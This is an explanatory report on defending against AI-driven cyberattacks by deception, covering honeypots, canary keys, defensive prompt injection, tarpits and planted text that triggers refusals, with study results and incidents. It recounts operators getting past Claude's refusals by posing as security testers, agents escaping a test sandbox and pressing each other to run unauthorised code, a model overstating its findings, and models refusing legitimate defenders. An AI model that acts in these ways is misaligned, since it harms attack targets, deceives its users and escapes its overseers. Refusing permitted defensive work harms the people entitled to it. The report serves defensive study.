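# Defending against AI misuse by deceiving the model instead of refusing

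## AI attackers, the limits of refusal, and what deception adds

Defensive deception against AI misuse means feeding an AI system something false so that a person who uses it to do harm fails, wastes time or sets off an alarm. AI misuse is using an AI system to do harm that its developer or the affected party has not permitted, such as breaking into computer networks, copying another company's model, collecting photographs for face recognition without consent, or extracting instructions for making weapons. Developers usually respond with refusal, in which a model or filter openly states that it will not comply. A deceptive defence lets the attempt continue and makes its results worthless or revealing. For example, a company can leave a fake password where an intruder's software will find it, or a developer can return a harmless answer that looks dangerous.

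### Attacking agents and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs software called a harness, which sends it instructions, a goal, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model outputs a command, such as a scan of a network address. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model, which outputs the next command. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness stops it. An attacking agent is a language model that plans and carries out an attack in this way, with little human direction.

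Such agents became practical only recently. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, attributes this to better coding and reasoning, the ability to run in loops with only occasional human input, and access to outside software. Much of that access uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools.

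Most of the output that the harness adds to the record comes from the target. Web pages, file names, error messages and source code comments reach the model as text alongside the operator's instructions, and a model can mistake a sentence in a file for an order. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting instructions in material that a model will process. The usual victim is an innocent user, such as a person whose email assistant opens a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

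Developers have made prompt injection harder. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) report in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* that some systems keep trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate channels, which makes crude overrides much less effective. But they also describe a program that refines injected text by trial and error against agents that browse the web, so agents are still vulnerable, including those used for attacks. When the target's owner plants the text, the technique is defensive prompt injection.

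### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it assessed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points per intrusion.

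Anthropic describes one sequence in which the agent spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw that let it send requests through the target's own server, and writing and testing code to exploit the flaw. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the group put its own effort into the harness that connected them.

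Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got past the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Their harness also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained volume of activity, and over the next ten days it banned accounts and warned victims.

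Claude also slowed the operators down by overstating its findings. It often reported credentials that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so people had to check its results. A defender who plants fake credentials gives them more to check. But Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study AI policy, think this underlying unreliability is fading quickly. They point to the software project curl, which received a flood of reports of invented vulnerabilities in 2025 but now receives more reports of confirmed ones than it did before AI tools. They also cite April 2026 tests in which the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help, though only against small and weakly defended networks.

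### Two defenders

GTG-1002 involved two kinds of defender with different powers. Anthropic, which owned the model, could read the operators' requests, train Claude to refuse them, close accounts and improve its filters. The organisations under attack saw only the traffic that reached their own systems and had no control over which requests Claude refused.

The target of an AI attack often cannot tell which model it faces, or whether the attacker is using several. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used OpenAI's models together with Claude. Neither developer could have seen all of such an attack in its own records. The target sees more of it but cannot make a model refuse. It does control its own systems, including most of the text that the attacking agent will read there.

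### Where refusal falls short

Refusal only restricts people who use a model on its developer's terms. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model on their own machines. They can then remove the filters around the model and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) until it stops refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and holds that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Researchers are working on weights that resist tampering, so that removing a safeguard would take nearly as much work as retraining the model. According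 to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), this approach is promising but hard to make robust.

This matters more because some open models are competent at hacking. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that appeared within about two months of the leading American models of the time. Kimi was competitive with them on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency attributing the low cost of these attacks to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models.

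Even on a hosted model, a persistent attacker learns from a refusal that this wording failed and that another is worth trying. Attack programs automate the search with an attacker's judge, a scorer that determines from each reply whether the attempt worked. Refusals follow predictable patterns, so the judge recognises them easily. Soosahabi and Namsani show mathematically that under broad conditions the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) likewise describes early, accurate refusals as a verifier that the attacker can use.

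Refusal can also stop people trying to repel an attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had this problem in July 2026. An autonomous agent system uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's processing software and ran code on one of its machines. It then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

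Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when the company tried to analyse that log with commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. It took hours instead of the usual days. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, a later company report identified the models that had "refused a large part of that work" as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

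Hugging Face added that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. The attacker's identity supports this, because the agents turned out to be OpenAI's own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they broke out of their isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test. Nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face, so no human was misusing them. Because their safeguards had been reduced, the incident shows little about how well normal ones would have restrained them, though it shows much about how safeguards hindered the victim.

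The lockout led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer, a technology newsletter, regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort for open models. It also reports that the US government had required developers to limit their models' cyber capabilities as a condition of release. A developer bound by that condition cannot simply relax its filters when a defender complains.

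*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models refuse to help defenders. It examined 2,390 requests, all for legitimate defence, that student teams made to the models during a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of all the requests, 34.3 percent of those for malware analysis and 43.8 percent of those for system hardening. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them.

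Models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed the claim from the requests that had included it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers. The GTG-1002 operators did make the same claim, so a developer that relaxes its rules for people who say they are defenders also relaxes them for attackers who pretend to be.

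The figures need some care because the three models date from 2024 and the count of refusals includes vague answers that avoided useful detail. The models refused none of the students' log-analysis requests, which suggests that Hugging Face's trouble came more from the live attack code in its logs than from the task.

### What counts as deception

Deception here means causing a false belief or a false working assumption. Including working assumptions lets the definition apply whether or not language models have beliefs. If an agent finds a fake database password and then uses it as if it were real, the defender has deceived the agent, regardless of what happened inside the model.

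Other defences can protect the same asset without deception. Suppose a web server stores a password to a customer database, and a flaw in the server lets outsiders read its files. The defender could fix the flaw (hardening), reject the intruder's connection (blocking), or move the password where the intruder cannot find it (hiding). A model's refusal is a form of blocking. Hiding keeps the intruder from learning the password but does not make them believe anything false. Deception would mean adding a fake password that opens nothing, solely for an intruder to find.

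Some techniques fall between refusal and deception. Tracebit, which sells decoys, makes "context bombs", planted text that stops, diverts or exhausts an attacking agent. Some of this text triggers the guardrails of the agent's own model. The text doesn't have to say anything false, and when it doesn't, the deception is in the fake credential or file that contains it.

Deception does not replace hardening, because a decoy leaves the real weaknesses in place. The National Cyber Security Centre found nothing new in the weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting in late 2026, and Hugging Face ended an intrusion into its own systems by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

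### Honeypots and canaries

Defenders were deceiving human intruders long before language models existed. A decoy is a fake asset meant to be mistaken for a real one, and a honeypot is an entire fake system. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025). Honeypots keep attackers busy and let defenders watch their methods. They also make attackers easier to find, because ordinary users have little reason to visit a fake server, so most activity on one is suspicious.

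Honeypot designers have always had to balance realism against risk. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a few services and is cheap and safe, but a skilled visitor soon recognizes it as fake. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system. It is more convincing but costs more, and it can do damage if an intruder takes it over. An early program called Honeyd simulated networks of machines and adjusted its outgoing traffic to fool scanning tools, but other researchers quickly showed that simple commands or hardware addresses could expose a simulated machine. Careless installation made detection even easier. One team wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000 such honeypots on the internet.

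A canary, or honeytoken, is a fake credential or file that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. It requires much less pretense because it does not have to hold a conversation with the intruder. Its main purpose is to help defenders discover break-ins sooner.

Since late 2022, researchers have used language models to generate honeypots' replies, hoping to match the realism of a real machine with only the resources a simulated one needs. Bridges and colleagues found only incremental progress in deployments. Most of the traffic comes from simple scripts, for which a language model is unnecessary, while skilled people can still tell the system is fake. They conclude that these honeypots are best suited to automated agents, which can follow up what they find but may lack an expert's suspicion.

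The Hugging Face breach shows why defenders might want decoys against agents in particular. The agents' few successful actions were buried among thousands of failed ones, and the company's alert system rated the danger too low and did not call the on-duty staff. An alarm from a password that no employee should use would have been much easier to interpret. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) lists eleven steps of the attack at which a canary could have been placed. Cox works for Tracebit, and the exercise is hypothetical, so it cannot show that the agents would have used the canaries. OpenAI's speakers at the 2026 Black Hat security conference also recommended honeytokens, partly because an agent that suspects a trap has to slow down.

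The same incident offers indirect evidence that planted text can steer an agent. OpenAI's models left messages for one another in shared storage, and agents did not always distrust the goals they found there. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But these messages came from fellow agents, and text planted by a target may influence an agent less.

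A defender can plant falsehoods in the attacker's surroundings, using honeypots and canaries, or in a model's answers, its training or the data it consumes.

| Where the deception enters | Who can use it | What is false | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | The owner of the target | A credential, a file or a whole system | A fake cloud password that raises an alarm when an agent tries it |
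| The answer | The owner of the model | The apparent success of a request | A harmless reply that the attacker's judge scores as a success, as Soosahabi and Namsani propose |
| The training | The owner of the model, before release | The model's apparent skill at a dangerous task | A model trained to give useless instructions when someone gets past its refusals |
| The data | Whoever publishes or supplies the data | What a text or image appears to contain | A photograph altered so that a face-recognition model trained on it goes wrong |

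These methods address different weaknesses of refusal. A decoy sits on the owner's network, so it works even if the attacker's model has open weights or no safeguards left. A misleading answer denies the attacker's judge a clear signal of whether an attempt succeeded. But deception does not help a defender whom a filter has mistaken for an attacker, and it can make that person's position worse. Hugging Face's responders could tell at once that the commercial models had refused, so they found another model. If those models had returned a plausible but false analysis of the attack, the responders might have acted on it.

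## Decoys and canary credentials that reveal an attacking agent

A canary is useful against an attacking agent only if the agent finds and uses it, and if legitimate users leave it alone.

### From planted bait to revoked access

A Symantec (2003) introduction to honeytokens describes a fake email to a company's chief financial officer that contains a login for a financial server. The server is a honeypot, so anyone who uses the login has been reading the officer's mail. If each executive's mailbox holds a different fake password, the password also shows which mailbox was read.

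Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, adapted the idea to attacking agents in a small test lab. The target was a mock API (an interface through which programs request data) that held made-up records. Exporting them required a valid key. A debugging page, of the kind programmers sometimes leave open by mistake, returned a fake key as bait.

An attacking agent requests the page, finds the fake key and sends an export request with it. All requests pass through a gateway, which recognises the key as a canary, refuses the export and logs an alarm. For the next 15 minutes, the gateway also rejects every other data request from that client, even one with a valid key, while other clients keep their access.

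### Why using a fake asset is strong evidence

Most intrusion alarms have to pick out an attacker's actions from similar actions by legitimate users. In an example from Symantec's article, hundreds of hospital staff may open patient records for different reasons, so software struggles to tell snooping from work. The hospital can add a fake record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. Nobody has a medical reason to open it, so a staff member who opens it is probably snooping.

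Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how strong this evidence is. After a client uses the bait, the odds that it is an intruder are:

odds before the alarm × (chance that an intruder uses the bait ÷ chance that a legitimate client uses it)

A canary can miss many intruders and still give reliable alarms, as long as legitimate clients almost never use it. Suppose, for illustration, that one client in 10,000 is an intruder, that half of all intruders use the bait, and that one legitimate client in a million uses it by accident. The odds are then about 50 to 1 that a client using the bait is an intruder. If only one intruder in ten used it, the odds would still be about 10 to 1. But if half of intruders and one legitimate client in a thousand used it, about 95 percent of alarms would be false.

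A 2003 Symantec article warned that accessing a honeytoken may not prove bad intent. An employee who opens a fake research plan may just be confused, so the defender needs other evidence to tell whether the access was malicious.

### Testing bait on people and on models

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) introduced a quick way to test how tempting bait is without building a real system. The 47 participants, 35 of them security professionals and the rest players of hacking competitions, looked at snapshots of what an intruder sees while exploring a web application, such as a list of files or the technical headers that a server sends with a page. Of the 174 snapshots, 80 were neutral, 23 contained a real weakness and 71 contained bait.

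Participants could mark any line as something they would attack or as a trap they would avoid, or leave it unmarked. They fell for a trap by marking a planted line for attack in 37 percent of answers to snapshots with bait, and recognised the trap in 15 percent.

Bait also drew people away from real weaknesses. For five kinds of bait, the researchers showed each participant the same weakness with and without bait nearby. Participants marked the weakness for attack 87 times without bait and 68 times with it, a fall of 22 percent. Only two of the five kinds had a statistically significant effect on their own.

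Researchers at Horizon3.ai, a security company, repeated the test with language models in *Honeyquest for LLMs*. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) summarise the results in the whitepaper *Hacking the Hackers*. The researchers gave the 174 snapshots to 21 models from ten providers and collected 10,962 answers, or three per model for each snapshot. The models took the bait 78.5 percent of the time, and each did so more often than the human average. Rates ranged from 61 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92 percent for four models.

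| What the snapshot contained | People who marked it for attack | Models that marked it for attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bait in a list of files | 42% | 82% |
| Bait in a server configuration file | 54% | 87% |
| Bait in a server's response headers | 36% | 84% |
| Bait in a log of web requests | 30% | 70% |
| All bait | 37% | 78.5% |
| Real weaknesses | 44% | 77.6% |

Bait did not divert the models from real weaknesses. They marked real weaknesses 9.9 percent more often when bait was present, though the difference was not statistically significant. Prinos and colleagues attribute the lack of diversion to agents working in parallel, which can pursue the bait and the real weakness at once. But the test involved no parallel work. A simpler explanation is that the models could mark any number of lines for attack without penalty, so they had no reason to choose between two promising ones.

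Models marked about twice as much of the bait as people did, and nearly twice as many of the real weaknesses. This could mean that models are both more gullible and more skilled, as the whitepaper concludes, or just that they mark more lines, since marking a line carried no penalty. In a real attack, each attempt takes time and risks discovery.

The whitepaper recommends obvious bait because models attacked conspicuous passwords and keys 83 to 100 percent of the time. According to the whitepaper, people recognise the same bait 46 to 66 percent of the time, but those figures match the rates at which participants in Kahlhofer and colleagues' study *attacked* such files, from 46 percent for "passwords.txt" to 66 percent for "private-key.pem". Participants did mark "passwords.txt" as a trap in about half of their answers, so obvious names deter some people, but the contrast with models is smaller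 than the whitepaper suggests.

### The gap between recognising a trap and avoiding it

Models in the study usually attacked traps even when they suspected one. When a model mentioned a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked a trap 73.4 percent of the time, and it acted on the suspicion by avoiding traps only 20 percent of the time. Across the 21 models, the rate of recognising traps had almost no correlation with the rate of falling for them (a rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match). Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 percent of its reasoning and fell for 73 percent of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10 percent and fell for 68 percent.

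Prinos and colleagues call this the recognition–action gap and conclude that defenders can no longer assume a capable attacker will avoid canaries. But their examples suggest that the 73 percent figure may mix different behaviours. Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as canaries, then attacked a third without recognising that it was also bait. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a very old version of the Apache web server was "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". In the original question set, that version number is a real weakness, so probing it was reasonable. In another example, which fits the claim better, a model called the file "passwords.txt" an obvious honeypot and attacked it anyway.

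The test also left out most of what an attacking agent does. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model gave one answer to one fixed prompt, without tools, memory or feedback. An agent that tries a fake key can change course when the request fails. hrbrmstr also notes that the results conflict with Tracebit's tests, in which warning agents about decoys sharply reduced their success. *Rouxii* (2026) has since examined similar questions using an autonomous attacker, with and without a warning. Horizon3.ai has a commercial interest too, since its page for *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) promotes its security-testing platform.

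### Decoys during a longer attack

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could act on what they found. The researchers built small web applications, each with a real flaw that led to a secret string, and gave the agents a command line and 30 minutes to find the string. They then added one trap at a time to the pages, such as a note giving the address of a fake administrator login page. They kept the flaw and the way to exploit it the same, and did not tell the agents that traps might be present.

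The three models that went through the full set of traps requested a decoy in 39 to 57 percent of runs. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, requested a decoy in 47 percent of these runs and took 79 percent of the bait in Horizon3.ai's test. The traps and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that tests of single answers overstate how often a working agent will set off an alarm.

Some agents touched a decoy and completed the attack anyway. DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 87 percent of the runs in which it touched a decoy and 85 percent of the others, so a canary would have revealed it without slowing it much. GPT-OSS 120B solved only 28 percent of the runs in which it touched a decoy and 65 percent of the others. Those figures alone don't prove that the decoys caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck may explore more. But the researchers also compared runs with and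 without traps, and the two most damaging kinds of trap reduced GPT-OSS's successes by roughly half to two thirds, which shows that some models can be diverted, contrary to the whitepaper's general conclusion.

These results come from five puzzle-like applications, with only five attempts for each combination of model, puzzle and trap.

### Bait beside a real weakness and bait in its place

A decoy can't expose an agent that never finds it. In the first of Ghifiardi's four studies, a debugging page leaked a real key. The decoys were elsewhere on the site: a backup file containing a canary key, and an old internal API listed in files that describe the site to visiting programs. The attacker was a small model with 9.7 billion parameters.

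The agent read the real key and exported the records in six requests, which took about a minute. It never requested a decoy. A second session used a version of the old API that would have returned endless pages of false leads, but the agent ignored that too. Both sessions used the same random seed and the same number of requests and tokens, so they amount to little more than one observation, which shows only that an agent can bypass decoys. In a third session, without decoys, the agent found the key but guessed the wrong export address until its time ran out.

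Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the real key had been and ran 60 sessions with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. The sessions formed 20 sets of three, with one session per condition in each set. The hardened and deceptive conditions both removed the real key, but only the deceptive condition replaced it with a canary.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the gateway revoked its access |
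|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening alone | A "not found" error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening and deception | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The difference between no defence and the full defence is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the defence had no effect, a set in which only one of the two sessions succeeded would be equally likely to favour either condition. The probability that all 20 such sets would favour the same condition is 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. Hardening alone and hardening with deception had the same outcome in every set.

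The canary therefore added detection but no measurable prevention, because removing the key had already closed the only route the agent knew to the records. The study shows that when a defender knows about a weakness, the protection comes from fixing it. It does not test whether a canary would stop a theft through a weakness the defender has missed, where an extra layer of defence would be most useful.

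In the one session without a revocation, the agent read the bait but sent a key that the gateway did not recognise. It then spent its remaining turns trying to reach a page that did not exist.

The study was also limited to one model, one target, and eight requests per session, and it gave the agent the relevant addresses in advance. Even with no exports in 20 sessions, the true success rate could be as high as 16 percent. Larger commercial models might behave differently.

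### Turning an alarm into a revocation

Ghifiardi's third study connected the gateway to a real honeypot program, OpenCanary, on Google Cloud to test whether an alarm from one system could cut off an attacker in another. OpenCanary imitated a login service and sent an alert to a small adapter program when a client tried to log in. The adapter accepted alerts only from the honeypot's own address, removed the submitted password and added a cryptographic signature. The gateway checked the signature and revoked that client's access.

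Without the signature, an intruder could forge an alert in a legitimate customer's name and have the defence lock that customer out. The gateway rejected forged alerts, repeated copies of genuine ones and any alert more than 30 seconds old. It also identified clients by their network connection rather than the address they claimed in their requests.

Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key, so that only the alarm could stop it. The gateway refused its export request 303 milliseconds after the honeypot login began, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The attacker was a fixed script, so the study tested the alarm system and not how a model behaves. The timing comes from a single measurement on a quiet network. Ghifiardi warns that cutting off a client by its network address could harm others who share it, as people in one office often do.

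The fourth study used groups of agents with different roles, such as exploring the target or collecting credentials. In one run, three of the five attacking agents used the canary 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. The gateway immediately cut each of them off, then refused 58 further requests from them. The other agents kept their access. Cutting off only the agents that use the canary protects innocent clients, but it lets the rest of an attacking group continue.

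No group exported any records, but the defence was not the only reason. In one run, the agents sent all 90 of their export requests to an address that did not exist. In another, six agents shared one slow machine and ran out of time after about five turns each. None of the runs was repeated.

### A legitimate agent that took the bait

Each group in the fourth study shared the target with one legitimate agent. In one run, this agent had the correct key in its instructions but still opened the debugging page, used the "leaked" key it found there, and lost its access.

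One case doesn't establish a rate, but it undermines the assumption that legitimate clients almost never use bait. A human employee with a working key rarely tries a stranger's, but a language model looking for a way to finish its task may treat any credential in its record as usable. In the earlier calculation, almost all alarms were correct when one legitimate client in a million used the bait by accident, but most were false when the rate rose to one in a thousand. An organisation whose customers connect through AI agents could face such an increase, though it would be less exposed if it placed its canaries where those agents have no reason to look. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with something narrow and reversible, such as a 15-minute revocation. How much false positives harm innocent users depends heavily on that response.

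### Decoy tools inside the defender's own agent

Attackers can also use prompt injection to hijack the defender's own agent. Canaries on the network may not reveal this, because the hijacked agent acts with its owner's permissions. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) puts the traps inside the agent instead.

AgentShield adds three fake tools to the agent's real ones, with names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server". The fake tools only return an error, and no ordinary task needs them, so a call to one suggests that the agent is following someone else's instructions. AgentShield also plants fake credentials and checks the agent's commands for them. A third check compares bank accounts, email addresses and web addresses with a list of approved values. The software inspects each command before the harness runs it and does not call another model.

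Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office settings, with attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish. It raised an alarm on 26 to 37 percent of all attack attempts. They consider this reasonable because the models ignored most of the hidden instructions, which left nothing to detect. It detected 117 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs on GPT-4o-mini, so the true false-alarm rate for such tasks is probably below 0.8 percent.

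The detection rates call for caution because the reported attack counts are hard to reconcile. In a separate comparison with another defence, Rassul and Rashid report no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in 512 unprotected runs, rather than 125, and a 10 percent success rate on GPT-4o-mini, or about 51 successful attacks rather than 129.

Most of the alarms came from checking where money and messages were going against a list of approved values, rather than from deception. On GPT-4o-mini this check raised 120 alarms and the fake tools raised 15. On GPT-5-mini the figures were 127 and 59, and on Llama 3.3 the fake tools raised none. The fake credentials raised no alarms in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files that contained them, but they did reveal attacks aimed specifically at stealing credentials.

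The decoy tools did show a gap like the one in Honeyquest. When the hidden instructions warned agents that a particular tool was a trap, the agents still called fake tools 87 times. But an attacker can avoid all three checks by making the agent use a real tool with approved values, for example to send private data to an approved contact.

Defenders can also set bait for an intruder who reaches the machine an agent runs on. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes adding a fake server to the configuration file that lists an agent's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections. An intruder who reads the file and tries to use the server triggers an alarm.

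### Detection and prevention

Detection prevents harm only if the alarm comes before the harm and something acts on it in time. The agent in Ghifiardi's first study took about a minute to steal the records. That is too fast for most human responders even when the alert reaches them, and at Hugging Face it did not reach them. Automatic revocation is fast enough, but it cannot recover data that the agent exported before it touched any bait.

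Whether an agent takes the bait before it finds the real weakness therefore matters as much as how often it takes the bait overall. AgentLSD comes closest to testing a weakness the defender has missed, since each application contained both a real flaw and a trap. Agents touched decoys in about half the runs, but this does not show how often they did so before finding the secret. A defender also cannot put a canary directly in front of a weakness they have not found.

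Planting more bait makes an agent more likely to encounter some early. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has planned a trial with at least two million honeytokens, 200,000 simple decoys in cloud systems and 20,000 inside private networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the aim is to gather evidence on where deception is useful. Such a trial would need a comparison group with the same hardening but no decoys, like the one in Ghifiardi's second study, to separate detection from prevention.

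A defender who finds a leaked key can combine hardening and deception by replacing it with a canary. This closes the route just as removing the key would, and it also identifies the next client that tries to use the canary.

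## Traps that stop or exhaust an attacking agent

After a canary raises an alarm, the agent keeps working until a person or a program cuts it off. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in Tracebit's earlier tests, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave defenders about eight minutes' warning. Some defenders therefore want the bait itself to stop the agent. They have tried planting instructions for the agent's model, planting text that makes the model refuse to continue, and building false environments that use up the agent's effort.

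### Planted instructions

Several groups proposed defensive prompt injection in late 2024. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes one result, Mantis, an open-source program that runs fake services next to a machine's real ones. One is a file server that lets anyone log in. Another is a web login page with a deliberate flaw that lets in visitors who type database commands into the form.

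Neither service sends instructions until a visitor breaks in. The break-in is good evidence that the visitor is an attacker, and Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. After the break-in, Mantis adds an instruction to the service's next reply and presents it as the final step of the attack. This worked better than telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Control codes hide the instruction on a human operator's screen, but the model still receives it.

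The instruction can lead the agent to run code on the attacker's machine, or it can send the agent into a tarpit, a service that holds it as long as possible. Mantis's tarpit is another file server, with an endless tree of directories. Whenever the agent opens a directory, the server creates more directories inside it, with names that suggest backups or keys, and repeats the instruction to keep searching. Each listing can add thousands of names to the agent's record, so an attacker who pays for a hosted model by the amount of text pays more for every step.

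Pasquini and colleagues tested the tarpit against three attacking agents, which used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three easy practice machines. Without a defence, the agents captured a secret file in about nine runs out of ten. With the tarpit, they captured it in 5 of 150 runs, and in 143 they kept going deeper into the trap's directories, without turning back, until the test ended.

When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent could not break into the decoy. Some agents repeatedly made errors attacking the fake login page and moved on to the machine's real service, so they never received the instruction.

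*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents CHeaT, a tool that plants defensive text in logs, file names, configuration files and hidden web page comments before any attack. It has six strategies and 15 techniques, only one of which needs prompt injection. Most of the others rely on plausible false information. For example, a defender can add a fake log entry saying that all known flaws have been fixed, or create a loop of three files, each giving the next as the location of the password. An agent that followed such a loop began to hallucinate hidden files after three times around and hidden credentials after eight.

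Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried wrapping the false information in prompt-injection wording. This helped a few techniques but made most less successful, often because the model or its provider recognised the wording as manipulation.

They then tested the whole defence on 11 practice machines, using the agent PentestGPT with GPT-4o. The agent attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten planted texts. It never found a way into a defended machine, which the paper reports as a 100 percent success rate for the defence. But the agent had also failed to break into four of the machines without the defence, including the two hardest. The test therefore shows protection on seven machines, against one model from 2024.

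Developers have since trained models to resist instructions that arrive in data, and harnesses increasingly include their own protections, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well the older traps still work by planting 13 of them, drawn from the work on Mantis and CHeaT, around 15 web applications with real, publicly known flaws. Four newer models each attacked every application three times. At least one attempt succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of a model with an application when there was no defence, and in the same number when all 13 traps were in place.

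Judging from the agents' records, resistance to injection seems to be only part of the reason. Agents ignored six of the traps because these had nothing to do with what they were investigating. They dropped five more after one or two quick checks, such as trying a fake account that led nowhere. The last two made no difference because the agents already had a working attack. The test was somewhat unfair to Mantis, which sends an instruction only after an agent has broken into a decoy, whereas the traps in this test were in place from the start.

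### Text that triggers a refusal

One of CHeaT's techniques is to plant text that triggers the attacking model's safeguards. Tracebit developed this idea into its context bombs. Attackers had already used the same idea against defenders. Cox mentions malware containing text written to make an AI system refuse to analyse it.

The defender puts a short passage on a forbidden topic inside a fake credential. When an agent searching the account reads the credential, its harness adds the passage to the record. The model then refuses, or the provider's filter rejects the request before the model can answer. Either way, the harness receives no next command. The passage stays in the record, so retries may keep failing until something removes it.

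An agent's context may already contain tens of thousands of tokens of other material when it finds the passage. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that text that triggers a refusal when presented alone mostly fails to do so in these conditions. The company therefore tested many candidates on agents doing routine work in a small simulated cloud account and kept only those that still triggered refusals. It mostly avoided passages about hacking, because an agent that has reached the passage has already been willing to hack.

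Tracebit then ran 152 attacks on a larger cloud test account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), with about 300 resources and ten deliberate routes of attack. Five models started with a low-level login and instructions to explore the account and have as much impact as possible without destroying anything. Some runs had no decoys, and the rest had one fake secret containing a context bomb.

| Models | What the agent achieved | Runs without a context bomb | Runs with one |
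|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five | Any of the ten attack routes | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack route | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack route | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack route | 80% | 22% |

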